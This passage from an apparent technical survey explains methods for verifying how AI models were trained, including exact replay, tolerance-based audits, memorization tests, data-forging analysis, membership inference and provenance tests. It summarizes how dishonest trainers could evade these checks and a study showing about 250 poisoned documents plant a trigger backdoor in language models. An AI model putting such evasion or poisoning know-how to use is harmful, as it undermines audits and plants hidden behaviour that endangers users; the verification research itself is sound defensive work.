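If the verifier can reproduce the training bit for bit, it can set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. The infinitesimal updates that defeated proof-of-learning no longer pass, because even a tiny discrepancy changes the hash. But the verifier needs the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image network on three types of Nvidia chip with the same seed, the same software and every deterministic option switched on. Repeated runs on the same type of chip produced identical networks, but the three types produced different networks, with accuracies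 of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

### A log of rounding directions

To get bit-for-bit identical results on different chips, Srivastava and colleagues have both parties compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round every layer's output to 32 bits. The differences between the chips' results are mostly far smaller than the spacing between 32-bit numbers, so rounding should remove them.

Rounding fails when a value lies close to the halfway point between two numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that both sides round to whole numbers. If the trainer's chip computes 7.4999 and the auditor's computes 7.5001, they round to 7 and 8, and a tiny difference becomes a large one. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But the auditor can't copy every direction. If the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, both round to 7 anyway, whereas an auditor who copied "down"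 would get 6. So the trainer logs a direction only for values near a halfway point and writes "ignore" for the rest.

With this log, every pairing of the three chip types gave identical weights for ResNet-50 trained from scratch (23 million weights) and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare (117 million). Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is the bigger problem. Packing five entries into each byte and compressing the result brings the log to about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. The GPT-2 log takes less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the model's weights at every step, but each step covered only 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, training this small model on Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would produce about 600 petabytes. Nearly all of it would be useless,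 since the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones will be needed.

The identical weights make it possible to settle disputes. A client who suspects the trainer asks an auditor to repeat the whole run. Both parties hash their weights at the same intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If they don't, the parties work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs, going left whenever the left-hand branches differ and right otherwise. For 1.1 million checkpoints, this takes 21 comparisons. A judge then needs to examine only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. The judge can penalize a trainer who cheated or an auditor who raised a false alarm. A trainer who refuses to answer fails the audit.

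This saves the judge a great deal of work, but the auditor still has to repeat the full training run. In principle, the log could also support spot checks, in which an auditor replays selected steps exactly from a saved checkpoint, though this would require storing more weights.

A dishonest trainer who knows which chip the auditor will use can choose the direction in borderline cases. With n such cases, there are 2ⁿ possible models to pick from. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough freedom to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because every one of these models follows the declared data and settings. They leave open what else a trainer could achieve. For reinforcement learning this deserves more worry than they give it, given how far floating-point differences alone shifted the disclosure rates in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*

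### A referee for competing trainers

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more trainers and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. It reduces the referee's work to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The client gets the correct model as long as at least one trainer is honest. Refereed learning, described earlier, relies on the same assumption to compare the accuracy of finished models.

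If two trainers return different weights, the referee proceeds as follows:

1. Each trainer sends hashes of N evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first one that differs, and the trainers rerun the segment before it, saving N checkpoints inside that segment. They repeat this until only one training step is left.
2. For that step, each trainer sends a hash for every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. The hash covers the operation's type, inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ.
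3. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the specification of the model. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle proof or the output of an earlier operation shows who is right. If they disagree about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

With N = 100, a dispute over a run of 1.1 million steps would take four rounds to narrow to a single step. The trainers would rerun about 1% of the training, compared with about 5% for N = 20. For the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, the larger N takes a few terabytes of storage instead of a few hundred gigabytes. The multi-level search also means the trainers don't have to hash the model at every step. Each hash takes about 15 seconds for a model of that size on an ordinary processor.

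The referee can convict a trainer on one wrong operation only if honest trainers always agree exactly. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of every sum. In a matrix multiplication, for example, different threads can compute different entries at the same time, but each entry's terms are added one after another in a set order. No rounding log is needed. The chips do lose some of their parallelism, which lengthens training by these amounts:

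| Model | Task | Extra time on a T4 chip | Extra time on an A100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | – | 126% |

Larger matrices keep a chip busy even with the fixed order, so the overhead should be more tolerable for large models on large chips. RepOps works only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one chip per trainer, which rules out frontier training for now. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to extend to many chips.

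The client also has to pay for at least two runs. With the A100 overhead for the 1-billion-parameter model, two trainers together use 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run. This may be acceptable to a company that buys training from strangers on the internet. Gensyn, which employs most of the paper's authors, wants to serve that market. A regulator would save nothing compared with retraining the model, and a second trainer would need the developer's data. If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee will still accept one of their false results.

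### Measuring how much honest machines disagree

*OVIG* lets the provider and the verifier use different chips and sets the tolerance by experiment. It is designed for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, data, settings and random seeds, so only one sequence of batches is correct.

Before the job starts, someone runs a short stretch of it honestly and replays it on several types of chip. The published tests used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. The tests compared the gradients from each replay one weight at a time and kept the largest difference for each weight. These differences were then sorted, and 23 percentiles were recorded, from the 1st to the 100th. Multiplying these percentiles by a safety factor of 3 gives the boundary. A second boundary covers differences relative to the size of the gradient.

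A single distance, as used in proof-of-learning, can hide a change that affects only a few weights. Suppose honest noise shifts each of 10,000 gradient entries by 0.001, for a total straight-line distance of 0.1. A cheat who shifts only one entry, by 0.1, produces the same distance. The percentile profile reveals the tampering because the largest difference is a hundred times the honest one. The researchers compare gradients rather than weights because clipping and scaling can shrink the traces of tampering before they reach the weights.

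The audit works as follows:

1. The provider trains the model and saves its state every s steps. It then commits to all the saved states in a Merkle tree and puts down a deposit.
2. Public randomness that appears only after the commitment selects some of the intervals between saved states.
3. Each member of a committee replays the selected intervals on its own hardware, starting from the saved state.
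4. At the end of each interval, the member computes one gradient from the replayed weights and another from the provider's weights, using the same batch, and checks that the differences lie within the boundary at every percentile.
5. If a majority accepts every interval, the provider gets paid and recovers the deposit. Otherwise it loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

The committee can save time by computing the percentiles from a random sample of weights. For one layer with 24.9 million weights, sampling 200,000 reduced the time from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds and hardly changed the boundary.

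The tests covered a language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. Even without the safety factor, a boundary measured on the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. A boundary can also be reused for a somewhat different job. The highest false rejection rate, 1.1%, came from applying a boundary from a mathematics dataset to general instructions.

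They then tried four ways of cheating: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating in lower precision, and altering the input data. The audit rejected every falsified interval it checked. The differences were typically at least 700 times the boundary, so these cases were easy to detect.

A harder test gave the attacker full knowledge of the boundary. The attacker added to each gradient a small push towards a chosen wrong answer, as large as the check would allow, for 100 steps. The targets were the 100 examples out of 10,000 on which the model's correct answer was least secure. With no check, the attack changed 86 of Qwen's 100 answers and all of the answers of the two classifiers. With the percentile boundary, it changed none. The table shows how many of the 100 answers it changed when the verifier used a single distance between weights instead:

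| Steps between saved states | Text classifier | Qwen3-4B | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 13 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 100 | 100 |

A similar attack in a longer run changed all ten of its targets but lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points, so an ordinary test score would not have revealed it.

Because the boundary still works with 2,000 steps between saved states, the provider can keep far fewer of them. For a million steps of training on one 24.9-million-weight layer of Qwen3-4B, storage fell from 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes, a factor of 1,996. With a committee of five and 5% of the intervals audited, the whole procedure added 14.3% to the computing needed for training, not counting the initial calibration. With 1% audited, it added 3.1%. The researchers estimate that the rounding log would have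 needed 4.75 times as much extra computing in this setting and about 1,150 times as much storage.

An audit of 5% of the intervals still has only a 5% chance of catching a provider who falsified just one. The deposit is supposed to make up for this. Let p be the chance of detection, f the chance of rejecting honest work, R the payment and S the part of the deposit at stake. If cheating saves C in costs and brings a further private benefit V when it goes unnoticed, honesty pays better as long as

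(p − f)(R + S) > C + (1 − p)V

With p = 5% and f = 0.5%, the payment and deposit together must exceed about 22C + 21V. In the fine-tuning example, a deposit of about $490 is enough. A frontier developer who would gain $100 million from a false claim would have to put more than $2 billion at risk. Regulators can impose fines instead of collecting deposits, but the same arithmetic applies. A government with strategic reasons to cheat may not be deterred by any financial penalty.

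The design of *OVIG* has other limits. It is meant to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients of the trained weights, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state. It assumes that most of the committee is honest and that nobody rigged the calibration, and it doesn't keep the data private during an audit. The boundary is based on a limited set of models, chips and settings, so a new type of chip could produce honest differences that nobody has measured.

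Deviations that are each small enough to pass might also add up over a long run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a replay scheme for privacy-preserving training that keeps a running total of the accepted discrepancies. The verifier issues a certificate only if this total stays below a limit.

### Statistics and spot checks

Checking statistics for every step could in principle catch cheating that random replays miss. *SciCheck*, written for scientists who want to verify each other's models, uses both methods. The scientist who trained the model submits statistics for every step, such as the loss, the size of the gradient and the shape of its distribution. The verifier trains its own reference model by the same procedure, then trains a separate network on the record of that run to recognize honest training. Finally, the verifier replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments of the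 submitted run.

One of the statistics, the "effective signal", is good at detecting reversed gradient signs. It is the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average of the squared entries. If a cheat reverses the sign of a share s of the entries, the squares don't change, but the average is multiplied by 1 − 2s, so the effective signal falls to (1 − 2s)² of its original value. Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. SciCheck rejects runs whose effective signal is less than 40% of the verifier's, which catches reversals of more than about 14–18%.

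The statistical detectors did little better than chance at catching fabrication. In this attack, the scientist trains for part of the run, stops, and fills in the remaining steps by repeating the statistics of the last genuine pass through the data with a little noise added. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, each of the three detectors rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time. No threshold could fix this, because the copied statistics come from honest training.

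Replaying random segments caught fabricated runs about as often as expected by chance. When a tenth of a run is fabricated, the chance that ten random draws all miss the false segments is at most 35%, and 31–49% of such runs passed in the experiments. When three tenths is fabricated, the chance is at most 3%, and 2–4% passed. When half is fabricated, it is at most 0.1%, and none passed. A verifier who wants a 95% chance of catching a run that is one-tenth fabricated needs to replay 29 segments.

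Hardware noise weakened the replays too. The image network's calculations did not repeat exactly, so the verifier had to accept errors of up to 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment, depending on the run used for calibration. One fabricated run passed even though the verifier picked a segment with 35 genuine steps followed by 15 false ones. The segment's error was 58%, below that verifier's limit of 65%.

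Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again. Nearly all of this went into the reference run and the network trained on it, while the ten replays took less than a second and a half. Replays alone did as well as the full method on two of the three types of network and slightly better on the third, where the effective-signal test rejected some honest runs. A verifier could probably drop the statistical layer and calibrate its tolerance on a much shorter run, as *OVIG* does, though the researchers did not test that version. The networks tested had at most 500,000 weights, and none of the attacks was designed to escape detection by replay.

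### What the methods save and whom they trust

| Method | What the checking side computes | Main cost to the trainer | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training with sampled replay | The sampled steps, on the same type of chip | 1.6–8.2% slower training, more for some layouts | The verifier |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | A full run by the auditor, a short segment by the judge | Higher precision and a very large log | One of the auditors |
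| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | One operation by the referee | Slower operations, and a second trainer | One of the trainers |
| *OVIG* | About 5% of the run, by each committee member | Saved states and a deposit | Most of the committee, and whoever calibrates the boundary |
| *SciCheck* | A full reference run and ten short segments | Checkpoints and statistics | The verifier |

Deterministic training looks like the best value for a frontier developer with a single regulator. On a $100 million run, replaying 1% of the steps would cost about $1 million, probably less than the developer loses through slower training. The regulator has to rent the same model of chip, but this seems fairly easy when a few models dominate the market. A measured tolerance makes more sense for outsourced fine-tuning, where providers use whatever hardware they have and the amounts at stake are small enough for a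 deposit to cover.

Each of these methods also requires someone other than the trainer to handle the weights, the data or both. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this for companies that fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret. The provider commits to the state of the model at the edges of small blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The customer later picks some blocks, and a sealed processor on the provider's premises recomputes them and reports only whether the results match the provider's within a tolerance. Training runs at nearly full speed on ordinary chips. The customer never sees the weights, but has to trust the processor's manufacturer and accept that cheating small enough to fall within the tolerance would go undetected.

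## Tests of which data a model was trained on

Spot checks that replay parts of a training run leave most of the training record unexamined, so Choi and colleagues add statistical tests of every segment. Their goal is a "proof-of-training-data", a protocol that shows which data produced a given set of weights.

Proof-of-training-data has to defeat every feasible forgery, whereas proof-of-learning only has to defeat forgeries that take less computing than real training. A valid proof-of-training-data is also a proof-of-learning, because anyone who knows the exact data and the size of the model can work out how much compute the training used.

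### Four ways to lie about the data

Choi and colleagues consider four kinds of false record:

- A different history: the prover presents another dataset that would, with honest training, lead to the same final weights.
- Omitted data: the record lists data that the prover skipped, such as safety examples.
- Added data: the prover also trained on data that the record does not list, such as pirated books or examples that plant a backdoor.
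- Joined checkpoints: no training connects two neighbouring checkpoints. For example, the prover may splice two runs together so that the early data of the second run never appears in the record.

A prover can skip some of the listed data and train on an equal amount of secret data instead, so the segment still contains the right number of training steps.

### The memorization test

A model predicts text from its most recent training steps slightly better than similar text from outside its training data, and this advantage fades as training continues. To measure the advantage, the verifier needs validation data, which the prover has held out of training. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

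M(d, W) = average loss on validation data − L(d, W)

where L(d, W) is the loss on d. If the validation loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.1, the score is 0.1. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so one score means little. The change in the score over a training segment is more informative:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Wᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment i, and Wᵢ₋₁ is the one before it. If a text's score rises from 0.02 at Wᵢ₋₁ to 0.10 at Wᵢ, ΔM is 0.08. In an honest record, the texts listed for a segment show their largest average rise in score at the end of that segment, and the verifier can check whether they do.

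The jumps also limit how much of the listed data the prover can have skipped. The verifier calculates ΔM for a sample of validation texts and chooses a cutoff, such as the median. Skipped texts should behave like validation texts, because the model trained on neither. It follows that

share omitted ≤ (share of listed texts below the cutoff) / (share of validation texts below the cutoff)

If the cutoff is the median, half of the validation texts fall below it. If 20% of the listed texts also fall below it, the prover omitted at most 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the listed texts from training. If it had omitted more, the omitted texts alone would have put more than 20% of the list below the median. The true share may be much smaller, because some texts the prover used also fall below the median. Choi and colleagues recommend a lower cutoff to reduce this overestimate. If 10% of validation texts but only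 1% of listed texts fall below the cutoff, the bound is 0.01/0.1 = 10%.

The formula assumes that the prover skipped texts at random. If it skipped only one type of text, such as safety examples, the skipped texts might score differently from the average validation text.

### Experiments and cost

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The largest jumps lined up with the true data order. Choi and colleagues then simulated several kinds of cheating:

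- When the prover skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the bound rose with the share omitted. Even the 5% case stood out from honest training, although the test looked at only 1% of the texts.
- When the prover spliced two runs together after the ninth checkpoint, the weights moved abnormally far at the join. The later checkpoints also showed no memory of the data before it.
- When the prover invented checkpoints by interpolation, it could make the validation loss look normal, but the expected jumps were missing.

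A high bound does not prove that the prover omitted anything, so the verifier replays a suspicious segment before drawing conclusions.

The pattern also appeared in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, a sample of 0.1% of the texts was still enough to detect it in the model with a billion weights, but it had nearly disappeared in the one with 70 million, because a low learning rate leaves weaker traces. These weaker traces are another reason to replay the last steps.

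The cost is easy to work out. For a 1% sample, the verifier computes the loss of the listed texts at two checkpoints, plus the loss of as many validation texts and as many texts from elsewhere in the run at the later one. That makes four losses, each of which takes about a third of the computing of a training step:

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the original compute

For a run that cost $60–120 million, this is $0.8–1.6 million. Replaying suspicious segments costs extra.

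### Deriving the random seed from the data

The memorization test does not rule out a different history, in which every listed step is genuine. The spoofs of proof-of-learning showed how a forger might look for one, by choosing convenient starting weights or designing batches that push the model in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues take away both freedoms by computing the random seed s from the dataset:

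s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a cryptographic hash, d₁ to dₐ are the training texts, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public formulas then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data.

Changing one letter of one text changes the seed, which changes all the starting weights and the order of the training data. To design a batch that pushes the weights in a certain direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that batch. But those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the contents of the batch.

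The prover can still try about 4.3 billion seeds by varying r. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is far too few to reach a chosen set of final weights. The hidden units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,567 such arrangements, and training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of them. If the arrangements are far apart, the chance of ending near a particular one is negligible. Nobody has proved that they are far apart in general, and the argument fails for simple linear models, where every start leads to the same final weights.

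The verifier also has to confirm that the prover followed the prescribed order. It samples texts listed for a segment and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for all the training data. If the order is false, about half should be above the median, and the probability that at least 65 out of 100 are is about 0.2%.

All this requires the prover to have the data before training on it. A developer that receives data in instalments can derive a new seed for each one, which would suit a run like Meta's, where the data mix changed during training. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data as it goes.

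### Small secret additions

The memorization test works only on texts that the prover has listed. In one GPT-2 experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more web text to a segment, and in another they added 5% more data, all of it computer code. The memorization scores did not reveal either addition, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and replaying the segment produced different weights. Even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, however, and the researchers acknowledge that smaller additions to a few segments would escape detection, so the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. A prover might also hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate so that the weights move less.

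A backdoor needs much less data than that. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the attack succeeded, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

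At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiments had nearly 60 times as many tokens.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

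Exact replay may do better against small additions. Suppose a developer spreads 250 secret documents over 250 steps of a run like Meta's. A verifier who replays a random 1% of the run's steps has a 92% chance of replaying at least one of those 250, and if training is deterministic, the hashes would not match. But if the verifier has to allow for hardware noise, one document in a batch of 16 million tokens would probably go undetected. Putting the documents into fewer steps would lower the risk of detection, but Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

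Poisoned data can also come from outsiders who publish it on the web for developers to collect. The developer may then list the data without knowing it is poisoned, and the record will pass every test because it is true. The record is still useful, because the auditor can search the data it lists.

*Training Witnesses* proposes a sealed log that answers exact questions about inclusion and exclusion, which the next section covers.

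### Can a record prove that data was absent?

A training record that looks complete may not show that a developer avoided certain data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied developers who say they have removed someone's data from a model, for instance after a request under European privacy law. Retraining without the data is expensive, so a developer might keep the old model and forge a record in which the data never appears.

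Forging is possible because different batches can have the same average gradient. For example, if a model has one weight w and a loss of (w − x)²/2 for each data point x, the gradient for one point is w − x. The batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} then both have an average gradient of w − 3, so they produce the same update. A developer who trained on {1, 5} can hide the 5 by reporting {2, 4}.

To forge a training step for a real network, Thudi and colleagues draw many random batches from the permitted data and keep the one whose update comes closest to the recorded checkpoint. The forged step passes if the difference is within the verifier's tolerance. They conclude that a training history cannot formally prove that a model was not trained on a given data point, and that an auditor has to examine the process that produced the model.

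How practical data forging is depends on how much error the verifier tolerates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forging errors with ordinary hardware noise on four small networks. In 32-bit arithmetic and one type of 16-bit arithmetic, replacing a whole batch caused errors at least 10,000 times larger than the noise. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format common in language-model training, the errors were still about 100 times larger. A verifier who set the tolerance based on the hardware noise would catch these forgeries.

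Replacing a single example, the case that matters to an individual author or patient, is harder to detect. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, such a replacement sometimes caused an error no larger than the noise and sometimes one about ten times larger. The right tolerance is also hard to know. In one test, replays on the original type of chip differed from the record by about 10⁻⁸, while replays on another type differed by up to 10⁻⁶.

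A verifier with the original hardware, software and seeds can require training to be reproduced without error. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues proved that existing forging methods cannot meet this standard. A better method would have to solve a system of equations, and most of the solutions would be invalid data, such as images with impossible pixel values. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid solution is infeasible even for simple models.

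More recent theory also suggests that forgeries are rare. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that the data points whose gradients match a target to within ε fill only a tiny part of the space of possible data. Under mild assumptions, their volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, a tolerance ten times tighter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger therefore has to construct unusual data, which an auditor might notice by comparing it with ordinary data. The theorems treat data as continuous numbers, so their implications for text are less clear.

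Seeds derived from the data are a more direct defence, but the developer has to adopt them before training, and they do not reveal data the developer never listed.

### Membership inference as evidence

Authors and publishers usually can't see the training records, so they can only look for traces of their work in the finished model. Membership inference means using a model's behaviour, usually its loss on a text, to try to tell whether it was trained on that text.

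An accuser who uses such a test as evidence must show that it rarely gives a positive result for models that did not train on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that accusers cannot show this, because they would need versions of the same model trained without the text and have neither the data nor the money to make them. Comparing the disputed text with newer texts does not solve the problem, because topics and style change over time and the test may detect those differences instead.

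Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, made the missing comparison between a model trained with certain documents and one trained without them. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated its official mid-training stage, which covers 50 billion tokens, but replaced a small part of the data with their own documents. To select these, they paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each of the 7,814 pairs. The institute's own run, which used the same seed and otherwise identical data, served as the model without the documents.

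Training on a document once raised the probability the model gave each of its tokens by about 2% on average. This was rarely enough to tell whether a particular document had been used. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the basic test identified 3.8% of the used ones. The best version, with adjusted scores and a separate threshold for each source, identified 31.4%. These results relied on a closer comparison model than any real accuser would have, and tests without a comparison model did little better than chance.

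If a developer used a tenth of the disputed documents, only about 30% of those that the basic test flags would be documents it used. A negative result from membership inference is even weaker evidence and gives almost no support to a developer's claim that it did not use a document. If the probability that the developer used the document was 50% before the test, a negative result lowers it to 49% with the basic test and 41% with the best version.

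The evidence is much stronger for collections. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs, each with one text from the collection and one unused text, give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needs 14 pairs if the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if it is the public checkpoint from before mid-training. A publisher could prepare by withholding a random selection of articles to serve as the unused texts. A close comparison model is harder to get, because most developers do not publish their data or training recipe.

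Without matched pairs of documents, an accuser comparing the two models could mistake training on similar papers for training on the disputed one. ArXiv papers that nobody had inserted gained 0.042 in log-likelihood per token because the altered run contained other arXiv papers, while a paper gained only 0.023 from its own insertion.

Repetition strengthens the signal. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers several times, the test began to catch most of them at between four and eight copies, and 89% of the average effect remained after the full official post-training recipe. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports a far higher threshold for text in the published training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia, where the loss-based signal stayed flat from 1 to 1,000 copies. Different setups explain some of the gap. Banaei's group inserted its documents late in training and had a nearly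 identical model for comparison, whereas an accuser with only the finished model has to separate memorization from other reasons a text may be easy to predict.

A positive result may also come from a different copy of the text. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard tests confuse training on an exact record with training on close variants of it. For example, a developer with a licence for one edition of a book could look guilty of copying another. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that the signals these tests detect mostly reflect word choice and differences between collections of text. It describes a court decision that relied entirely on documents and company admissions, not on technical analysis of the model. An accused developer can answer a positive result with a training record,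 forged or genuine. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines such rebuttals.

Authors can get sounder evidence by planting a canary, a special piece of text, in a document before they publish it, which is one option in the 2024 position paper. Suppose an author picks one random string out of 1,000 and publishes it. A model that never trained on that string would have only a one in 1,000 chance of rating it more likely than the other 999, whatever else is in its training data. The paper also endorses watermarking data and getting the model to reproduce the text. These methods can support an accusation that a developer trained on the text, but their failure does not show that the developer left it out.

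### Claims of independent origin

A developer may also say that it trained a model from scratch when it started from someone else's. Tests for this can have exact error rates, because model owners know which parts of their own training they randomized.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the training data. Models remember later texts better than earlier ones, and traces of this survive fine-tuning. The owner of the original model proceeds as follows:

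1. Take a random sample of training texts and note each one's position in the training order.
2. Obtain the probability that the suspect model gives each text, and divide it by the probability from an unrelated reference model to correct for difficulty.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between position and corrected probability.

If the owner shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can show a correlation only by chance, even if it trained on the same texts. The owner can therefore compute an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least as strong. An owner who accuses only when the p-value is below 0.0001 will wrongly accuse about one unrelated model in 10,000.

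The correlations are typically 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With a million texts, chance correlations are about 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001. A correlation of 0.01 is ten times that and has a p-value below 10⁻²².

The test can also check a developer's claims about its own data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that one Pythia model almost certainly trained on a dataset with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), although it is documented as trained on the version without them. Unlike the memorization test of Choi's group, their test required no intermediate checkpoints.

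*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models directly. The test matches each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model comes from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. If the models started from separate random weights, the numbering of the units is arbitrary, so the matches are in random order. This again gives an exact p-value, which the test combines across layers.

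| What the suspect provides | What else the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weights of the other model | Detected all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models |
| Probabilities for chosen texts | Training data in order | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but 6 of 41 derived models |
| Generated text only | Training data in order | Median p-value of 0.025 from 1.3 million tokens of an unaltered model |
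| Generated text only | Copies of the original with the end of training repeated in a new order | Median p-value of 0.001 from 640 tokens of a 7-billion-weight model |

The weight test worked even on a model that had been trained on 750 billion more tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2. When the tester had access to probabilities, the three derived models that came closest to evading detection had lost much of their quality in fine-tuning. Someone trying to hide a model's origin may therefore have to make the model worse.

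A cheat with access to the weights can evade the simple weight test more easily by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change how the model works. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which matches the units twice using two different internal signals and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree. The second test detected every related pair, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works for models of different shapes, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to build Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the first test's p-values, its p-values are not exact, but they behaved like exact ones across 141 unrelated pairs.

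Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one learned by imitating the other's answers, so a developer that copied a competitor this way would pass. Both kinds of test also require the auditor to suspect a particular original, so neither can rule out that the model was derived from an unknown or secret one. To confirm that a model started from scratch, the auditor would need a training record whose starting weights come from a seed derived from the data.

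## Records sealed during training

In most of the methods described so far, the developer commits to a record only after training ends. A dishonest developer can therefore work backwards from the final weights by interpolating checkpoints, reversing the order of a run, or looking for permitted batches that explain an update made with forbidden ones. Even in *OVIG*, the provider can change its saved states until it commits to them at the end of training.

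In *Training Witnesses*, by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, a recording program runs alongside the training code on the trainer's machine and adds a signed record of each update to a log as it happens. The trainer can't rewrite the record of update 500 after seeing where update 1,000 led, or wait to learn which updates the verifier will check before creating the records. The trainer could still plan a false history in advance and feed it to the recorder in order, so the recorder also replays randomly chosen updates.

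### One record per update

At the start, the trainer registers the initial weights, the optimizer state and the update function. The update function is a compiled program that takes only the weights, the optimizer state and a batch, and returns new weights and a new optimizer state. The recorder also measures the program's size, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data inside it.

For each update, the recorder does the following:

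1. It stores a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update has run, it stores the fingerprint of the new weights and the hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a random number from these entries, the previous record and a secret. If the number falls below a set limit, which happens for 1% of updates in the main tests, the recorder replays the update.
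4. For a replay, it restores the earlier weights and state and runs the registered function on the logged batch. It compares the resulting fingerprint, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the trainer's.

The trainer has to commit to an update before learning whether it will be replayed. The secret changes after every use, so the trainer cannot try slightly different updates until one avoids being replayed.

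Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so altering an old record breaks the chain from that point on. The recorder signs each record with a single-use key, then derives the next key from it by a one-way function, so someone who steals the current key can't re-sign earlier records. The model's fingerprint after one update must also match its fingerprint before the next, which exposes most attempts to hide extra training between the two.

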